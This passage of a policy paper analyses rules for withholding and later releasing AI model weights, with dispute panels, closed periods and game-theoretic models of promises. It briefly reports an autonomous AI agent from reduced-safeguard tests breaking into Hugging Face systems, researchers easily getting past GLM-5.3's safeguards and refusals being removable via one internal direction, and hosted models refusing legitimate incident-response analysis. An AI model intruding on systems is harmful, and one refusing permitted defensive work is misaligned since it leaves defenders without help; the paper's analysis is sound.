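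An appeal should concern only conflicts of interest, serious procedural mistakes or important new evidence. Three members of the standing list who did not sit on the panel could hear it. If nobody can hear an appeal within the time allowed, the panel's decision should become final. This rule would avoid a problem that arose at the WTO, whose Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that lost before a panel could then prevent the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody could hear.

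### Withholding while the dispute continues

The developer should withhold the weights until the panel has decided and any appeal is over. It could continue to offer hosted access, because it can switch that off. An international court of arbitration made a similar distinction in another Indus dispute, over India's Kishenganga hydroelectric project. In September 2011 it let India continue most of the work but prohibited permanent structures in the riverbed that might prevent the river's full flow from being restored. This delayed India somewhat but kept Pakistan from effectively losing the case before the court ruled. The main ruling came 17 months later and allowed India to divert water for the project, with conditions.

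The Indus treaty also shows that no such procedure, even one with a fair panel, can make an unwilling party stay in an agreement. India announced in April 2025 that it was holding the treaty in abeyance.

As the example of a six-month study showed, a positive expected gain is not enough to justify an irreversible release when better information is coming. This argument comes from two independent papers published in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry, studies irreversible investments. Both papers show that the argument holds even for someone with no particular aversion to risk. The value of being able to choose after learning more is called option value.

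Suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit of 8, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it would also cause a loss of 100. Immediate release is worth 8 − 0.05 × 100, or 3. A perfect test would reduce the total by 1, but the developer could then publish only if the model is safe, which it is in 95 per cent of cases. Waiting for the test is therefore worth 0.95 × 8 − 1, or 6.6.

In practice, tests are sometimes wrong and disputes take time. The table compares several cases, assuming that each month of delay reduces the payoff by 0.6. Immediate release is worth 3 in every case.

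| Test | Delay | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 6.6 | Wait |
| Catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones | None | 4.9 | Wait |
| Catches 50% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones | None | 2.8 | Release |
| Perfect | 4 months | 4.2 | Wait |
| Perfect | 8 months | 1.8 | Release |
| Catches 80% and wrongly fails 10% | 4 months | 2.5 | Release |

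Whether the duty to withhold a model is defensible depends on the panel's methods and deadlines. A long delay can be justified if the test is good, but a mediocre test can justify only a short delay, and combining it with a long one is worse than not testing at all.

More generally, suppose that release brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a loss L, and that testing and delay cost c in total. With a perfect test, waiting is better than immediate release by p(L − B) − c. In the example, the test is worth its cost of 1 whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1/92, or about 1.1 per cent. Six weeks of delay would add 0.9 to the cost and raise that figure to about 2.1 per cent. If an outsider had already published a similar model, so that the release could add a loss of only 20, a 5 per cent chance would not justify even the test. The panel should then end the case early, subject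 to the agreement's clause on outsiders.

The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within 1 per cent. Still, the example shows that a modest but credible doubt can justify a short delay when the possible harm is large. It also gives equal weight to everyone's gains and losses, whereas a developer would receive much of the benefit and bear only a little of the harm.

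### Who has to prove what

Some disputes will end without a clear answer. In May, for instance, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. This finding left open whether the conclusion was true. If a panel similarly cannot tell whether a threshold has been crossed, what happens to the weights depends on which side has the burden of proof.

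The challenger should have to produce specific evidence, such as a higher score from better fine-tuning or a mistake in the original test. The burden of proof should then pass to the developer, which can most easily run further tests and would otherwise benefit from weak ones.

A presumption can simplify these disputes. In METR's sample framework, a model counts as having reached the risk tier if it performs as well on biology tests as certain models whose own developers took precautions, unless better evidence indicates otherwise. A developer would not publish the weights of a model in that tier. Signatories could adopt the same rule for hacking, with an agreed list of reference models. The developer could rebut the presumption with more realistic tests.

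The standard of proof is how sure the panel must be. Civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which is far too lenient here. In the example, publication has a positive expected value only if the chance of disaster is below 8 per cent, so a developer that proved its model was 90 per cent likely to be safe would still fall short. A bare majority of the panel therefore shouldn't be enough to clear a model for release. Four votes out of five would be a better rule, because if two experts still think a model is over the threshold, there is good reason to doubt that it is safe.

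Because no developer near the frontier could prove that its model is safe in the real world, the agreement should state the standard in terms of test results. It could require the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate to be below the threshold, after an agreed amount of fine-tuning. With a threshold of 20 per cent, a model that succeeded once in ten attempts would fail, since its interval extends to about 45 per cent. If the developer ran more tests and the model succeeded 10 times in 100 attempts, the interval would end at about 18 per cent and the model would pass, because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same success rate.

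### Rivals who challenge in order to delay

A closed developer could lose customers to a free model, so delaying its release by even six weeks might benefit that developer considerably. Several rivals could also take turns, each filing a new challenge when the last one failed. In a market where the leading open model can change within a month or two, these delays could seriously harm a company that had followed every rule.

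A single filing deadline prevents most of this. The panel would hear all challenges to the same file together and accept no more after day 10 without important evidence that was unavailable earlier. Dismissing baseless challenges by day 14 would limit the harm they cause. The agreement could also require a commercial rival to bring its challenge through an independent evaluator, who would first have to reproduce the worrying result.

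Penalties for abusing the challenge process are reasonable, but losing a challenge is poor evidence of abuse. In the example, waiting was clearly the right choice given a 5 per cent chance of disaster, even though 19 out of 20 such models would turn out to be safe. If every unsuccessful challenger had to compensate the developer, evaluators would stay silent in the cases where checking is worthwhile. The panel should charge costs only when a challenger has invented evidence, hidden contrary results or repeated a claim that an earlier panel rejected. After a second offence, it could suspend the challenger's filing rights for a year.

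Fear of retaliation should discourage open-weight developers from filing frivolous challenges, because each will soon have its own model before the panel. A company that never publishes weights doesn't face that risk, so it could instead pay a deposit when it files, which the panel would return unless it found the challenge abusive.

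## Releasing weights after a closed period

Many developers now offer hosted access to a model first and publish its weights days or weeks later. The closed period is the time between a model's first use by outsiders and the publication of its weights. An agreement can set how long this period lasts or what must happen before it ends.

### What a closed period is for

During a closed period, the developer can watch how people try to misuse the model and improve its safeguards while it still controls them. Defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a copy without safeguards. People who find software flaws have long followed a similar practice, telling the company privately and publishing the details only after it has had time to prepare a fix.

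The developer can also still decide not to publish the weights, so it can act if the first weeks of use reveal something the tests missed.

A short closed period is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If serious attempts occur on a hosted service once every 100 days on average, the chance of seeing at least one within t days is 1 − e<sup>−t/100</sup>, which is 10 per cent for 11 days and 93 per cent for 264 days. Careful misusers who know that the weights will be available in two weeks can also wait, to avoid leaving the provider a record of their plans. An uneventful closed period is therefore better evidence about careless misusers than about dangerous ones.

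### How long developers have waited

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | 264 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Same day | None |
| gpt-oss | August 5, 2025 | Same day | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 25, 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | 11 days |

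OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, before the largest. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Unlike in the recent cases, OpenAI did not offer the public hosted access to the largest version. It could study how people used the smaller versions, but it had no large hosted service on which to watch for misuse.

On the day it announced R1, DeepSeek published the model and six smaller ones trained on its outputs. A same-day release can still follow careful testing. OpenAI tested gpt-oss carefully before launching it, but defenders elsewhere could not use the model early.

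Moonshot waited eleven days before releasing the weights of both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, which presumably made that model less of a concern. The interval seems to reflect a product schedule more than a judgment about risk. Eleven days is also short for an outside evaluation. CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI finished a preliminary report on Kimi K3 within the closed period, but only by running fewer tests than usual.

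### GLM-5.3 and its security partners

In June 2026, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as offering "technical access without borders", according to SemiAnalysis. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, speaking to Reuters, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

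Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from further training. During that training, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on the ExploitBench browser tasks rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. On ExploitGym, a similar set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within the longer time limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

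Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them. If a developer can misjudge its own model by this much, it has good reason to pause before releasing the weights.

Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from launch day, with safeguards meant to reject malicious requests. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, only vetted security partners could use its more sensitive exploit features. OpenAI and Anthropic make a similar distinction for their strongest hacking models but have no plan to publish the weights. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, which would end the restriction, and acknowledged that it would then be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

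According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released the weights on August 25, three days before the two-week closed period was due to end. Perhaps the evaluation finished early. Z.ai's model card describes its benchmark methods in detail but omits what the safety evaluation found, what the partners did and what changed as a result. Anthropic's researchers easily got past the model's safeguards in September, so the closed period may not have hardened it much.

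Z.ai probably published the weights while many of the flaws it knew about were still unfixed. On the day of the launch, it opened a public ledger of flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. The ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, of which 53 were public and 2,383 still under embargo (baeke.info, 2026). On average, the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years. To fix all the embargoed flaws in eleven days, maintainers would have had to fix about 217 a day. They may have fixed some before the launch without announcing it, and an attacker using GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the same flaws.

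Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, apparently while those of the full model were still private. Flash had already attracted users on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha. It has about 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, so it needs much less hardware. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. An agreement should therefore specify whether a closed period covers smaller related models, since they may reach more people.

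Z.ai kept a little control over the full model through its licence. A company that sells access to the model must first pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. According to noze, Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. The review requirement is closer to a safety condition than anything in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, but it covers far fewer hosts, and the licence for Flash does not include it.

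### A ladder of stages

Thinking Machines proposes a more gradual route. The developer widens access in stages, each of which has its own purpose.

| Stage | Who gets access | What the stage is for |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access | Selected defenders | Finding weaknesses and repairing them |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building specialised tools for detection and repair |
| Access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
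| Monitored general access | The public | Learning what kinds of misuse appear |
| Open weights | Anyone | Independent use, study and modification |

Anthropic used the first stage in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could strengthen their software. The argument for the second stage, hosted fine-tuning, is that a specialised model can be a better defensive tool than a general one. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Hosted fine-tuning also lets misusers do more than ordinary hosted access does, though the provider can still cut them off.

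The third stage addresses the loss of outside research when models stay closed. Open weights allowed researchers to discover that some models' refusals depend largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Both findings helped explain why refusals are so easy to remove. Vetted researchers could do such work on a model that is still private, but giving them their own copies creates more opportunities for theft or leaks, so supervised work on the developer's machines is safer.

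GLM-5.3 went through the first and fourth stages at the same time, and Kimi K3 went straight to the fourth. Neither developer had announced what it would need to learn before going further. Thinking Machines says each move should depend on evidence about the model and on how well prepared the outside world is, but it has not yet defined sufficient evidence or a way to measure preparedness. It also wants models to move through the stages quickly, because lessons about defending against one model lose value when the next arrives.

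### The chance that defenders finish first

Early access protects people only if defenders finish their work in time. Commey describes this as a race in which selected defenders receive the model at the start and take a random amount of time to put protections in place. Adversaries also take a random amount of time to find a substitute, for instance by stealing the weights or using a rival's model. The developer publishes the weights after τ years. The defenders get a head start only if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes.

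Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish and λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, both per year. Commey assumes that the rates are constant and that the two times are independent. The probability that the defenders finish during a very short interval dt at time t is μe<sup>−μt</sup> dt. The probability that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start until publication gives the chance of a head start:

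P = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>τ</sup> μe<sup>−(μ+λ)t</sup> dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the defenders would win if the developer never published. The part in brackets is the chance that one side or the other finishes before publication.

Commey's illustrative rates are μ = 2.5 per year for defenders and λ = 0.95 per year for adversaries, so defenders take about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. In a less favourable example, μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, so defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months.

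| Closed period | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 1% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| 264 days | 66% | 11% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No publication | 72% | 11% |

At the first pair of rates, the closed periods of 2026 give defenders about a one-in-fourteen chance of winning. A three-month closed period would give them a much better chance, but extending it from six months to a year would add little. In the less favourable example, adversaries nearly always win, even with a very long closed period.

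For a closed period as short as eleven days, the adversaries' speed hardly affects the defenders' chance. At Commey's first rates, that chance is 7.2 per cent. It would rise to only 7.3 per cent if the adversaries could never find a substitute, but to 14 per cent if the defenders worked twice as fast. A developer that will wait only eleven days can therefore do more good by paying people to write and install patches than by trying to keep adversaries away from other models.

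Over a longer period, substitutes matter more, and one developer's waiting is worth much less if its competitors do not wait too. Commey adds together the rates for different routes. If theft and other routes account for the original rate of 0.95 a year, and rivals also publish a comparable open-weight model every six months on average, the total rises by 2 a year. The chance of a head start from a one-year closed period then falls from 70 to 46 per cent.

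Assuming a constant rate probably makes short closed periods look more effective than they are. It implies that defenders who haven't finished yet are as likely to finish on the first day as on any later day. In practice, somebody has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it, which can hardly all be done in one day. The formula also leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders. On the other hand, it counts protection that arrives a day after publication as a failure, even though that protection may still stop most attacks.

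Landolt and colleagues also studied the timing of releases. According to Commey, they use a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond, and they focus on giving defenders the model first. Commey's model adds the adversaries' independent search for a substitute, the share of defenders who get early access, and the time those defenders need to use it.

### When waiting beats publishing at once

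Besides providing a head start, publishing late delays the benefits of open weights, and never publishing gives them up. Commey therefore compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms, counting later benefits and harms less. The comparison includes misuse by opportunists and the irreversible harm from publication. The scores below have no natural unit, so only the differences between them matter.

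| Policy | Score at Commey's starting values | Best policy in the main set of cases | Best policy in the widest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted or other controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

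At the starting values, the defender-first policy does slightly better. Its best closed period is 1.72 years, more than 50 times the eleven days that Moonshot and Z.ai allowed. Commey warns against treating this figure as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

The percentages come from varying thirteen of the model's inputs across 2,048 combinations, and they show how easily the answer changes. Because the combinations are not equally plausible, the 31.3 per cent figure for a defender-first release is not the probability that it is the right choice. Controlled access is best in only 2.5 per cent of cases in the quarter of the main set with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. It is also best much more often in the widest set than in the narrowest, where the figure is only 7.7 per cent.

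The defender-first policy wins 642 of the main cases, but 118 of those wins are also narrow, with margins below 0.01, compared with a typical winning margin of 0.227 across all the cases. Someone who already favoured open or closed models could choose reasonable-looking inputs that supported their view. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure before deciding, especially how quickly defenders work, how many people would misuse a free model, and how soon adversaries could find another.

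It is uncertain whether delaying the release of weights holds back defenders more than adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, ordinary defenders find a substitute much faster than sophisticated adversaries, and after a year immediate release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. Open weights may help a security team a great deal if its requests to hosted models are refused, but they add little if it already has good access to those models.

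### The defenders' case against delay

Hugging Face's security team had that experience in July 2026. The company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its production systems. The team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions, identify signs of the intrusion and find which passwords and access keys it had affected.

The team first tried leading models through their providers' commercial interfaces. The models refused to help because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, which their safeguards treated as malicious. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis, according to Commey. Using a local model also meant the team did not have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company.

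GLM-5.2's weights had been public only since June 16. If Z.ai had kept them private for two months, Hugging Face would have needed an older open model or special permission from Z.ai. Nobody had planned this use, which is a strong point in the defenders' favour. A developer can give early access to security companies it knows, but it cannot predict which organisation will be attacked next month.

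The incident does not show that open weights make everyone safer. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own internal tests, run with reduced safeguards, so the attacker had not needed a downloadable model. Commey notes that nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same evidence, so it is uncertain how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Attackers also use open tools. Axios noted that in the week GLM-5.3 launched, researchers at the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it also had recent experience of what such agents could do.

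Hugging Face recommended that providers keep the safeguards on their hosted models and that defenders have a vetted model of their own ready for work the hosted models refuse. These recommendations are compatible with a closed period, since a developer could supply a private copy to a hospital network or a national response team without publishing the weights. A provider could also offer an emergency mode that lets identified responders analyse real attacks in an isolated workspace, with full records for later review.

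These measures work best for organisations large enough to arrange them beforehand. Commey initially assumes a reach of 0.48 for selected defenders, compared with 1.00 for open weights and 0.18 for ordinary controlled access. Whatever the true figures, early access for a chosen group probably leaves out many small organisations and volunteer maintainers. A fair closed period needs a quick way for them to apply, and money to help those who can't run the model or act on its findings.

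### Release by date, milestone or lag

A fixed release date is the easiest rule to check. Everyone knows when the closed period ends, and customers can plan for it. But meeting the date doesn't show that anyone has used the time well. Two weeks may be ample for a model that adds little to existing risks and far too short for one that has just uncovered thousands of flaws.

Commey prefers to tie a defender-first release to concrete milestones, including tested patches, protection for important systems, coverage of widely used open-source software, and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the fixes. For GLM-5.3, the milestone could have been maintainers repairing 90 per cent of the most serious flaws in Z.ai's ledger and the main distributors shipping the repairs.

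Such a milestone could discourage the search for flaws, because a developer that had to repair every new discovery before publication would have a reason to stop looking. The parties could avoid this by freezing the list of flaws on a set day, perhaps a month into the closed period, and handling later discoveries separately unless one was exceptionally serious. They should also count repairs that people have installed rather than those merely written, since a patch protects nobody until it is installed.

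Someone independent needs to decide whether defenders have met a milestone, because the developer may want to say yes too soon and partners with exclusive access may prefer to say no. A clearinghouse for software flaws could provide much of the evidence. In July 2026 the White House announced one called Gold Eagle, which receives AI-assisted findings, checks them and sends them to the government and infrastructure operators who need them. The announcement did not include repair times, which would be the most important figure for a release agreement.

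A third option is to release the weights once the model is far enough behind the best closed models. For example, developers might agree to wait until six months after any developer's closed model first reached the same level of hacking ability. Defenders would then have had at least six months to work with a comparable model.

GLM-5.2 shows how much the effect of a six-month rule would depend on the choice of test. On short hacking tasks, UK AISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. By that measure, Z.ai would have had to wait until August to release the weights, about two months later than it did, and Hugging Face would not have had them in July. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performed more like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The wait would then have ended in May, before GLM-5.2 existed, so the rule would not have delayed its release.

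A lag also measures only how long defenders have had to prepare. Six months of access to a better closed model helps a hospital only if somebody uses it to improve the hospital's security. Like other rules that compare open models with the closed frontier, this one would hold open developers back if closed developers slowed down.

The most sensible rule would probably combine an earliest release date with a few milestones. The date would guarantee some time for outside testing, and the milestones would prevent publication before urgent repairs were complete. The lag could be one piece of evidence for setting that date. The parties would need to review the plan if a rival published equivalent weights, if the model became much cheaper to run, or if the promised repairs were not made.

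### The pressure of a promised date

Postponing an announced release date is difficult because customers have made plans, hosting companies may have reserved chips, and a delay could look like a broken promise. Competition adds to the pressure to release on time. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on a general index of ability at launch, so Z.ai could expect another open model to overtake it before long.

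The developer can then end up releasing the weights because the date has arrived, instead of using the time before it to decide whether to release them. If the government assessment of Kimi K3 had been much worse, it would still have reached Moonshot when users were already expecting the weights within days.

Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it postponed gpt-oss, but that decision depended on the company's willingness to disappoint people. An agreement can make postponement easier by not promising a fixed release date. The developer would instead announce the earliest possible date together with the conditions for release. If the tests or repairs were unfinished by then, the weights would automatically stay private, and nobody would have to argue for a last-minute delay.

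The wording should also rule out early publication. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 three days ahead of schedule, which didn't break its promise because it had given the date as a target. Under an agreement, however, other signatories might rely on those three days to finish their tests or install fixes, so ending a closed period early should need the same approval as any other change to the plan.

### Whether eventual release is a credible promise

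Users who accept a closed period expect to get the weights in the end, but they have some reason to doubt that they will. Commey points out that hosted access gives a developer subscription income, information about how people use the model and customers who depend on its service. The developer gets these benefits whether or not the delay improves security. A company with a profitable hosted product could therefore keep finding reasons to postpone releasing the weights.

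Some of a developer's reasons for delaying the release of weights might be good. Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end with open weights, which is the right policy for a model that turns out to be too dangerous. But outsiders must then judge whether a continued delay is due to danger or to revenue, and they can do so only if the developer says in advance what evidence would justify a delay.

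Developers of open models also gain from keeping such promises, because publishing weights can bring them users, persuade other companies to build compatible products and weaken a competitor that charges for something similar. Moonshot and Z.ai published on time, and OpenAI eventually released the largest version of GPT-2. These cases are encouraging, but Moonshot and Z.ai waited less than two weeks and gave up very little in that time.

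A long closed period makes the promise easier to keep, because the model will have lost much of its commercial value by the time the period ends, but it also makes the promise less useful. If open-weight models stay only months behind the closed frontier at hacking, a model near that frontier today could have several open equivalents in a year, and few defenders would then still need its weights.

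Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can always open a closed model later, so an agreement does not have to enforce eventual release as strictly as withholding. If a developer misses a release date, the panel that settles threshold disputes could ask it for a safety reason backed by evidence. If the panel accepted the reason, it would extend the deadline by perhaps 60 days, after which the developer would have to make its case again. If the panel found the reason purely commercial, it could set a new date, which the developer could still meet.

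## Why a developer might break a promise to withhold

Other signatories have to judge how believable a promise to withhold is before they rely on it, because nobody can undo a breach. A developer is most tempted to break the promise when it has a finished, valuable model and has already received most of what it wanted in return.

### How a sensible promise becomes costly to keep

Suppose a developer promises to withhold its next model if tests show it crosses the red line for hacking. In return, a rival leaves hacking material out of the training of its own next model, a choice it cannot quickly reverse. The developer gains 12 units from this round of models if it keeps its promise, but 52 if it publishes, because no other open model has the same skills. If the rival had expected the developer to publish, it would have kept the hacking material, and both companies would have published and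 gained 2 each.

When the developer makes the promise, keeping it looks worthwhile, because 12 is better than 2. Once the rival has trained its weaker model, publishing is worth 40 more than withholding, even though nothing unexpected has happened and the developer still wants the same things. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

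Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described the problem for governments. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But people know that the government will want to protect houses once they are built, so they build them and the government builds the dams and levees. Patents are another example. The promise of a patent gives someone a reason to work on an invention, but once the invention exists, people would benefit more if anyone could use it freely. A finished AI model is in much the same position, since the developer has already paid for the training and copies cost almost nothing.

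The government in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the whole future each time it decides, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem. It ignores only the effect of its decision on what people did earlier in anticipation of it, because those actions are already in the past. As Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains, the government also wants what its citizens want. Even so, nobody believes its announcement unless it can bind itself.

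A developer's interests differ from the public's, which makes its promise to withhold a model harder to believe. The promise can also become harder to keep if the model's abilities surprise the developer. Z.ai found that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected, and a developer in that position might have to withhold a model that it never thought its promise would cover.

### What a developer gains by publishing

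Adoption is the best-documented gain from releasing weights, since people download the most popular open models hundreds of thousands or millions of times. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* that one reason for this demand is that a company offering hosted access can change its interface without its customers' agreement. Meta has also said that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines costs about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and has acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on its models, according to Commey.

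Downloads do not necessarily bring in money, however. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that opens its model and later competes with a newcomer for a customer. Openness increases use at first, but the newcomer can learn from the open model and may then win the customer.

Publishing can also weaken a rival's paid product by giving customers a free substitute. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes openness as a way to enter markets where customers care most about price. AISI's cost comparison shows that open models can be much cheaper than closed ones, but it does not show how much revenue closed developers have lost as a result.

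The evidence that openness helps a developer hire researchers is weaker. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that it does, by improving the developer's reputation. The assumption is based on a 2003 paper about open-source software, which may not apply to a company that can offer researchers very high salaries and a lot of computing power.

Evidence of state favour is easier to find in policy documents than in company accounts. Commey notes that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models. A US memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling systems used for national security, which is easier if the agency has its own copy of the weights. China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for cross-border open-source communities. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026),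 in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools suggest that governments may be much less supportive of a model that helps people hack into hospitals' computer systems.

The developer has to weigh these gains against the hosted revenue it would lose and any share of the harm it would bear. Commey writes a laboratory's payoff as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share that falls on the laboratory. Suppose publishing would add 60 to profit and cause 200 of harm. If the laboratory bears 10 per cent of the harm, it gains 40, while everyone together is 140 worse off. It would lose its reason to publish only if it bore at least 30 per cent.

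### When future cooperation outweighs the gain

A developer that expects to build more models also has something to lose from breaking its promise. In Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party leaves an agreement that no outside party enforces if and only if its immediate gain from leaving exceeds the expected present value of staying in.

Let V be the value to the developer of one round of cooperation, compared with having no agreement. In the first example, V is 12 − 2, or 10. Let δ be the weight that the developer gives to the next round relative to the present one, so that a benefit two rounds away has a weight of δ². If a breach ends cooperation for good, the developer loses δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps its promise if the one-time gain from a breach, G, satisfies

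G ≤ δV/(1 − δ)

With V at 10, a developer with a δ of 0.8 keeps its promise if the gain from publishing is no more than 40. With a δ of 0.9, the limit is 90. The developer in the example, whose gain is exactly 40, would just keep its promise at 0.8. At 0.75 the limit is 30, so it would publish.

These limits assume that the other signatories never forgive a breach. If they resume cooperation after n rounds, the developer loses only V(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

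| Weight on the next round (δ) | Largest gain resisted if cooperation never resumes | If it resumes after four rounds | If it resumes after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 23.6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 31.0 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 35.2 | 9.5 |

A developer has much less reason to keep its promise if it expects the other signatories to let it back into the agreement within a year. Forgiveness is quite likely, because the other signatories also lose the benefits of cooperation for as long as they refuse to deal with that developer. The prospect of forgiveness matters most for patient developers, who would otherwise lose the most by being shut out.

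The weight δ also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a developer discounts the next round by 2 per cent and sees a 10 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse before then for some other reason. Its δ is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88, so it will keep its promise if the gain from breaking it is no more than 75. If the chance of collapse is 30 per cent, that limit falls to 22. Doubts about whether an agreement will last can therefore make signatories more likely to break it, even if they would all prefer it to last.

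The other signatories would normally detect a breach at once, because anyone can see that the weights have been published. But a developer could leak its own weights and blame a thief. If it has an even chance of being believed, its expected loss is halved, and the limit at a δ of 0.9 falls from 90 to 45.

Concern for reputation can sometimes be enough to make a modest promise credible but not an ambitious one. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, compare a central bank's "temptation" to break a promise of low inflation with the "enforcement" that comes from losing credibility. In their example, breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain now and an equal loss in the next period. Because the bank gives less weight to the later loss, it cannot credibly promise zero inflation, but it can credibly promise a rate between zero and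 the one it would choose without any promise. Similarly, developers might keep a promise to withhold the few models above a red line but break one that covered every model near the frontier.

### What irreversibility changes

In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank's broken promise is followed by one period of high inflation, and then everything continues as before. Published weights, by contrast, stay available even if the other signatories stop cooperating with the developer. The threat of lost cooperation therefore protects the public only if it prevents the first breach.

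An obvious way for another company to retaliate against a developer that breaks its promise would be to publish dangerous weights of its own. That would reduce the developer's advantage, but it would also give misusers another model, and most of the victims would have had no part in the dispute. The retaliating company might also suffer from attacks or the political reaction. Its threat is therefore time-inconsistent, like the original promise, because it may no longer be worth carrying out once the developer has released its model.

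A breach can also leave the signatories with less to cooperate on. Once a model that writes exploits is public, they have less reason to withhold similar models. They may still want to cooperate on biology, and might keep the offending developer in the agreement for that purpose. The developer would then lose only part of V.

The threat fails if a single release is worth more than all future cooperation. Suppose V is 10, δ is 0.9, and the gain from a breach starts at 20 and grows by 20 per cent with each generation of models. After nine increases the gain is 103, which is above the limit of 90.

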